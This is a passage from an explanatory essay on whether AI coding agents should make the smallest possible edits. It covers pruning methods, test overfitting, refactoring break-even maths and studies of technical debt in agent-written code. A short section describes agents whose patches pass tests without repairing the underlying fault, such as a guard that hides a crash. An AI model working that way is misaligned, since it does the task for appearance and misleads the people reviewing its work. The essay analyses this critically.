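| Removed pieces that were unneeded (precision) | 65.7% | 46.3% |
| Unneeded pieces that were removed (recall) | 35.5% | 67.3% |
| Patches that still worked | 98.2% | 89.1% |

The self-audit removes less code than test-based pruning, and more of what it removes is unneeded. Test-based pruning finds almost twice as much of the unneeded code, but more than half of what it removes was needed.

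Test-based pruning is less safe than it looks in the last row. Of its 2,495 patches, 1,468 had only one piece of code, so the program couldn't remove anything from them. The roughly 272 failures must all have come from the other 1,027, so more than a quarter of the patches it could have changed stopped working. If the self-audit's 1.8% failure rate refers to all the patches it checked, it broke about 7% of the 1,540 patches it removed code from.

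The precision figures aren't directly comparable either, because the two methods ran on different patches. About 17% of the pieces were unneeded in the self-audit's set and 12% in the other, so deleting pieces at random would have had those precisions. Both methods were about four times as precise as random deletion, so much of the gap between them may come from the difference in patches.

Test-based pruning could be used on only 37% of patches. For most of the others, the agent hadn't left a test that the program could run separately. Pruning also needs a test run for every piece of a patch, whereas a self-audit takes one more request to a model. Stopping the agent as soon as its own tests pass takes even less computation, but it removes almost nothing, because the agent has already made most of the unnecessary edits by then.

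### Why the deletions go wrong

Test-based pruning mostly goes wrong when no available test checks the code it removes. Suppose an agent fixes `parse_date` to handle both empty text and text containing only spaces, but writes a test only for empty text. The pruning program removes the code for spaces and, because every test still passes, leaves it out. The patch then fails if the benchmark has a test for spaces; otherwise, a user may find the bug later.

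The project's existing tests are a particularly weak guide because they were written before the fix. With those tests alone, precision was 22% and only 80% of the patches still worked.

Tests written by agents can also keep unneeded code in place. If an agent adds a type guard and a test for it, removing the guard makes that test fail, so the guard stays. In a simulation across nearly all the patches, this happened to 617 of 2,717 unneeded pieces of code.

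The self-audit works without tests, but it relies on the judgment of a model that may have added the extra code on purpose. Agents write most of their unneeded code as part of the intended fix, so they can probably justify much of it. The models did distinguish somewhat between needed and unneeded code. They dropped 40.5% of the pieces that added behavior absent from the developer's version, 14.7% of the pieces that no test required but whose behavior matched the developer's version, and only 2.6% of the pieces that the tests required.

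Whether a deletion counts as a mistake also depends on the oracle. Under the more lenient rule, which credits any change in behavior, the self-audit's precision drops from 65.7% to 16.4%, because most of what it removes changes behavior, even if the developer's version doesn't make the same change.

Combining the two methods helped little. When Goel and colleagues counted only the pieces that both methods had chosen, precision was 67.7%, barely above the self-audit's, and recall fell to 27.1%.

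About one deletion in three removes needed code, so it would be better for an agent to show the audit to the person reviewing the patch than to delete anything automatically. The reviewer could then start with the pieces the model couldn't justify. The same approach could work for a document such as the museum's plan, which has no tests to run. If an agent had to give a reason for each changed sentence, it might be able to justify the new launch date but not the change from "we'll" to "the museum will". Goel and colleagues tested the audit only on code, so how well it would work on prose is unknown.

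## When does the smallest change give a worse result?

Pruning can delete code that no test covers, but an agent can also leave out something necessary by aiming for a short diff. A short change might hide a fault instead of repairing it, or conflict with another part of the project. It might also be harmless by itself but belong to a series of twenty that together take more work than a proper reorganization. Some of these problems require a larger diff, but a different small one is enough for others.

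### Hiding a fault instead of repairing it

Suppose the museum's audio guide reads its stops from a text file with one stop per line:

```
def read_stops(text):
    return text.split("\n")

def play(stop):
    show(titles[stop])
```

The file lists 24 stops and ends with a line break, so splitting it at the line breaks produces a 25th entry, which is empty. After the last stop, the guide tries to play the empty entry and crashes. An agent asked to fix the crash could add a guard:

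```
 def play(stop):
+    if stop == "": return
     show(titles[stop])
```

The crash is gone, and a test that plays the whole tour passes. But the list still has 25 entries, so a progress display would show "24 of 25" to visitors at the last stop. The cause is in `read_stops`, and Python has a function that ignores the final line break:

```
-    return text.split("\n")
+    return text.splitlines()
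```

The size of the patches doesn't show which is better. Each is a single piece that is required for the test to pass, so both have perfect necessity precision. The guard changes fewer lines (one inserted, against one deleted and one inserted), but the repair changes fewer tokens (two edits against six).

If the request was for a working guide, the guard doesn't count as a minimal edit, because it doesn't achieve the request. But people usually report what they saw, which here was a crash, and an agent that takes the report literally will consider the task finished once the crash is gone.

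The guard can still be the better short-term change. If visitors are queuing for headsets and five other programs use `read_stops`, a guard in one place is safer than a change that affects all of them. The agent should then report that the list is still one entry too long.

A repair *overfits* its tests if it passes them without meeting the requirement behind them. Smith and others discussed this problem in *Is the Cure Worse than the Disease?* (2015), well before the current agents. Goel and colleagues cite more recent work by Wang, Pradel and Liu, who found that many patches passing SWE-bench's tests behave differently from the developer's fix on inputs the tests don't cover. Different behavior isn't always wrong, but some of these patches probably miss part of what the developer fixed.

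Asking for the smallest patch that passes the tests makes overfitting more likely, because anything the tests don't check looks unnecessary. About a third of the seemingly unnecessary pieces that Goel and colleagues probed added behavior that the developer's version also had. Agents that cut their patches down to what the tests require would have lost that behavior.

A narrow fix can also cause later tasks to fail. In *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents series of three maintenance tasks from real Python projects. In one series, the agent had to make a scheduling program work under Python 3, which lacks some names that Python 2 provides. The project's developer had defined the missing names once for the whole file, but the agent replaced them only in the function that the task used. Both versions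 passed the tests for that task and the next. In the third task, the agent succeeded when it started from the developer's code, but eight of ten tests failed when it started from its own, because other parts of the file still used the missing names.

This case makes the narrow fix look somewhat worse than it was. The code that failed came from the project's real history, where programmers could rely on the developer's definitions. Programmers working from the agent's version would probably have noticed the missing names when they first ran their code.

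### Contradicting the rest of the project

A change can be right where the agent makes it and wrong elsewhere. Suppose the headsets' settings give the sleep delay in minutes, but the code for the screen expects seconds. With a delay of 10, the screen goes dark after 10 seconds. An agent could correct this in the function that both the screen and the battery timer use:

```
 def sleep_delay():
-    return settings["sleep_after"]
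+    return settings["sleep_after"] * 60
```

The screen now stays on for ten minutes. But the battery timer already multiplied the value by 60, so it now waits 36,000 seconds, or ten hours. The diff doesn't show this. Multiplying by 60 in the screen's code would have been just as short a change and left the battery timer alone.

To choose between these edits, the agent has to find every place that calls the function. The norm limits only changes, so the agent can reasonably read 50 files to change one line.

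Sometimes the request requires changes in several places. If someone asks for the function to return seconds, the agent also has to correct the battery timer and any documentation that mentions minutes. No test will fail if the documentation is wrong, so a reviewer who relied on tests alone would consider that correction unnecessary. An impact penalty wouldn't help either if it never penalizes the agent for work left undone.

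Duplicated code makes a small fix more likely to be incomplete. If an agent fixes a fault in only one copy of a calculation, the fault remains in the others. *More Code, Less Reuse* (Huang, Jaisri and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2009 study by Juergens and others as evidence that inconsistent updates to copied code are a major source of defects.

### When one refactoring costs less than many small edits

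Imagine that the museum's closing time appears in six places in the guide's program. Each time the museum changes it, the minimal edit deletes six lines and inserts six. A refactoring could put the closing time in one place, at a cost of 60 changed lines, and each later change would then take two lines instead of 12. If a refactoring costs R changed lines once and saves k lines on each later change, the number of later changes needed to pay for it is:

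```
n = R / k
```

Here n is 60 / 10 = 6, so if the museum changes its hours twice a year, the refactoring breaks even after three years.

Some lines take more work than others, so it helps to measure work in routine lines. Suppose a refactored line takes twice the effort to review, because refactoring changes code that already works, and a separate pull request adds waiting and coordination equivalent to 20 routine lines. R is then 2 × 60 + 20 = 140, and it takes 14 later changes for the refactoring to save as much work as it required.

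But someone who updates six copies can miss one. If the chance is 2% for each copy, the chance of missing at least one is 1 − 0.98^6, or 11.4%, compared with 2% when there is only one copy. If finding and correcting a wrong closing time takes as much work as 100 lines, the refactoring saves an average of another 9.4 lines' worth of work per change. That raises k to 19.4 and lowers n to 7.2.

Nobody knows how many later changes there will be. A simple way to include this is to let p be the chance, after each change, that another one will follow. The expected number of later changes is then p / (1 − p), so the refactoring is worthwhile on average if:

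```
k × p / (1 - p) > R
```

| Costs included | R | k | Later changes needed | Smallest p that justifies it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed lines only | 60 | 10 | 6 | 86% |
| Review and coordination too | 140 | 10 | 14 | 93% |
| Missed copies as well | 140 | 19.4 | 7.2 | 88% |

If p is 80%, the team can expect four more changes and should leave the copies alone. If p is 90%, it can expect nine, and whether the refactoring is worthwhile depends on what the team includes in the comparison.

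Waiting until the next change to refactor also adds only 10 to 20 lines of effort, and the team learns a little more about how often the closing time changes. If the team refactors code that nobody ever changes again, it wastes between 60 and 140 lines of effort. An agent correcting one closing time usually can't tell which case it is in, but the museum's staff know whether the hours change every season. The agent can help them decide by counting past changes in the file's history.

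Refactoring may also reduce the tokens agents use in later reviews, even of changes that don't involve the duplicated code. Gullstrand Heander, Borg and colleagues (2026), in *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review*, had AI agents review and correct 465 agent-written pull requests. They scored the code in the affected files from 1 to 10 with CodeHealth, a measure of how easy code is to maintain. Among pull requests of the same size, each extra point was associated with 3.5% to 6.1% fewer tokens. A typical pull request in the best group scored 6.9 points higher than one in the worst, which works out to about 22% to 35% fewer tokens.

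Keeping pull requests small therefore doesn't remove the disadvantage of working in poor code. But the association disappeared when the researchers also adjusted for file size, so a refactoring that leaves the files just as long might not help. One of the researchers works for CodeScene, which produces the score.

### Do small edits cause the problems in AI-written code?

Several studies have found signs of *technical debt* (shortcuts that save work now but create more later) in AI-written code. Most of these studies describe agents that wrote too much code or wrote it badly, so they offer little support for criticism of minimal edits.

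Huang and colleagues looked for duplicated logic in 617 pull requests to one open-source project, crewAI. They used embeddings to compare each new function with the project's existing functions, then scored each pull request by its closest match. The average score was 0.287 for agents and 0.153 for people. Both averages are low for the closest match in a whole project, possibly because many pull requests added no functions and scored zero. If so, part of the gap would reflect how often agents add functions at all.

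Duplication of this kind usually makes a patch larger, because calling an existing function takes fewer lines than writing another. The smaller patch would therefore also have been the better one. Excessive caution could still contribute, because reusing a function sometimes means changing it first, and an agent that avoids touching existing code will write its own. In a wider set of 3,858 pull requests, agents added about as many lines as people on average (24 against 23) but removed fewer (17 against 26). The smaller number of removals fits this explanation, although the researchers don't mark that difference as statistically significant.

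Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, is the subject of a larger study. He, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, compared 806 open-source projects that adopted it, nearly all in 2024 and early 2025, with 1,380 similar projects that didn't. The projects that adopted Cursor wrote code several times as fast in the first month, but the gain faded after two months. Over the whole period, the number of warnings from automatic code checks rose by 30.3% and cognitive complexity by 41.6%. (The paper's discussion section gives about 25% for complexity.)

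Much of this increase came from having more code. When the researchers held codebase size constant, adopting Cursor had no clear effect on warnings, and its effect on complexity fell to about 9%. They didn't measure the size of individual edits. If anything, their results suggest that these projects would have been better off adding less code.

Cursor had no statistically significant effect on duplicated lines, which seems to conflict with the crewAI result. But the tool in the Cursor study detects long stretches of nearly identical code, while the comparison of functions can detect two that do the same job but are written differently. Agents could be producing more of these equivalent functions without copying more code nearly line for line.

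When people postpone a cleanup, often nobody does it later. In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) used automatic checks to find problems that AI tools had introduced in about 302,600 commits. Most were signs of poor structure or style, not errors, and 22.7% of the problems the researchers tracked were still in the latest version of the project. The others had disappeared, but that includes cases where somebody deleted the code without setting out to fix the problem.

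The most direct evidence comes from Pan and colleagues, who ran every later task in a series twice. The agent started once from the developers' code and once from the code it had left behind itself. The task, model and tests were the same, so the difference shows what it cost the agent to build on its own work. The study covered five coding systems, each with two models:

| State of the agent's own code at the start | Later tasks | Change in new tasks solved | Change in tasks solved with all earlier tests passing |
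|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 1,996 | −5.6 points | −14.0 points |
| Some earlier tests already fail | 1,349 | −7.6 points | −21.9 points |
| All earlier tests pass | 647 | −1.4 points | +2.3 points |

In the last row, both differences are small enough to be due to chance, so agents had no measurable trouble building on their own code when it still passed the earlier tests. The worse results came from faults that agents had already left in their code.

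Few of those faults seem to come from changing too little. In 28% of the cases with failing tests, the agent hadn't produced a valid change for the previous task. In 38%, the code ran but did the wrong thing. Another 26% involved missing names or mismatched inputs, which can happen when an agent updates one place but misses another. But some tests expect the exact names the developers chose, so not all of these cases are real inconsistencies.

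An agent's mistake in one task can carry over into the next. In one case, an agent had to add a way to load a patch from a piece of text. Its version dropped the line endings and failed the tests. In the next task, the agent read its earlier code, copied the same mistake into another function and failed again. The small size of the first edit didn't cause the mistake, since the developer's solution was also only a few lines long.

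Pan and colleagues also checked whether the size of the agent's earlier change, relative to the developers', predicted how well the next task went. They found no association, but they could have missed a modest one because only 53 tasks went better when starting from the agent's code and 36 when starting from the developers'. As expected from the break-even calculation, earlier changes were more likely to help when they touched functions that the next task also needed to change. However, the researchers could identify those functions only afterwards.

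Three tasks are too few to test the worry about gradual duplication. In the closing-time example, the refactoring took between 6 and 14 later changes to save as much effort as it required, so a series of three would have shown only the added effort.

### Added tests can be worth the extra lines

A new test is the clearest example of a useful addition to the smallest change. A bug fix works without one, so an agent following the norm strictly would leave it out. But in Goel and colleagues' experiment with planted bugs, the tests that agents had added caught 68.1% of the bugs, far more than the older tests in the same files. The benchmark's own tests for each task caught 77.1%. The agents' tests caught 102 of the bugs that the benchmark's tests missed, which is 22.7% of the missed bugs and 5.2% of all the bugs planted.

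For a team using an agent, the comparison with the older tests matters more, because the benchmark's tests check the fix itself, and the team doesn't have such tests yet when it asks for the fix.

The benefit depends on what the tests cover. The agents' tests caught 73.2% of the bugs planted in code that the task needed, but only 31.2% of those in surplus code. Many tests were also added too late to show that they detect the original fault. Only 8.7% of the patches with added tests had a test that failed before the fix and passed afterwards. A test that has never failed may be checking something else, or it may pass because it was written to expect the agent's mistake.

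Someone also has to read and maintain the tests that agents write, and about 60% of all the lines that agents changed on SWE-bench Verified were in test files. One or two tests that fail without the fix seem well worth that work, especially since earlier failures did so much harm in the three-task series. Twenty tests for input checks that nobody requested are harder to justify.

### Where should an agent stop?

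People who want to avoid these failures disagree about what an agent should do with the problems it finds along the way. Under strict minimalism, it makes the smallest change that achieves the request and nothing more. Some programmers instead clean up whatever code they touch, a habit known as the boy scout rule. A middle course is for the agent to complete the fix, including everything that has to change with it, and to report the rest as separate proposals. Here is how an agent following each policy would probably handle the museum's cases:

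| Case | Strict minimalism | Clean up whatever one touches | Complete the fix and report the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| The guide crashes after the last stop | Adds the guard or repairs the list, whichever counts as smaller | Repairs the list and tidies the code around it | Repairs the list |
| The screen goes dark after 10 seconds | Changes one line, perhaps in the wrong place | Makes all the timers use seconds | Corrects the screen's code and mentions the mixed units |
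| The closing time changes | Updates six copies | Updates the time and merges the copies | Updates six copies and proposes merging them |
| A bug fix has no test | Adds none | Adds tests for the fix and for nearby code | Adds a test for the fix |

A strict rule of making the smallest change is predictable. An agent usually knows less about a shared file than the people who maintain it, so a rule that leaves little to its judgment protects choices it doesn't understand. This is useful when editing a colleague's prose, where the agent could mistake a deliberate "we'll" for a slip. But the rule works badly when the agent assumes it has done what was asked because the test passes or because it followed the request's exact words.

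The boy scout rule suits problems that nobody will come back to. The agent has already read the code, so cleaning it up takes less work now than later. But the cleanup hides the fix among other changes and can conflict with colleagues' work. A programmer following the rule might tidy a few places a week, whereas an agent could change hundreds, and agents asked to keep refactoring often fail to stop when they should. The rule makes more sense in a private project, or when the project's guide includes it.

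The best default for a shared file seems to be for the agent to complete the fix and report anything else it notices. This repairs the cause of the problem and the places that depend on it, and leaves decisions about reorganization to people who know more about the file's future. However, almost any change could be described as part of a complete fix. One way to limit the fix is to include a change only if the file would be wrong, broken or contradictory without it. The agent should separately propose changes that would only make the file tidier.

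The proposals have to be few and specific, or people will stop reading them. "The closing time appears in six places and has changed four times this year, and merging them would take about 60 lines" gives the team enough information to decide, while "The code could be cleaner" doesn't.

When someone asks for a broad rewrite, even the smallest edit that fulfills the request is large. If the events manager asks for the whole plan in plain language for new volunteers, and her colleagues have agreed, an agent that changes five words hasn't done what she asked. Minimal change then applies to the plan's content rather than its wording, so the dates, times and main entrance should stay the same even though nearly every sentence changes. A diff won't help much with checking this, so the agent could list the facts it kept and point out any it had to change.

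A request to merge the six closing times is also broad, and the merge should leave the program's behavior unchanged, though that may be impossible. If five copies are set to 5:00 and one to 5:30, merging them all has to change the time somewhere. The 5:30 could be a mistake, or it could be the closing time of the museum's café, so the agent should ask before it merges that copy.
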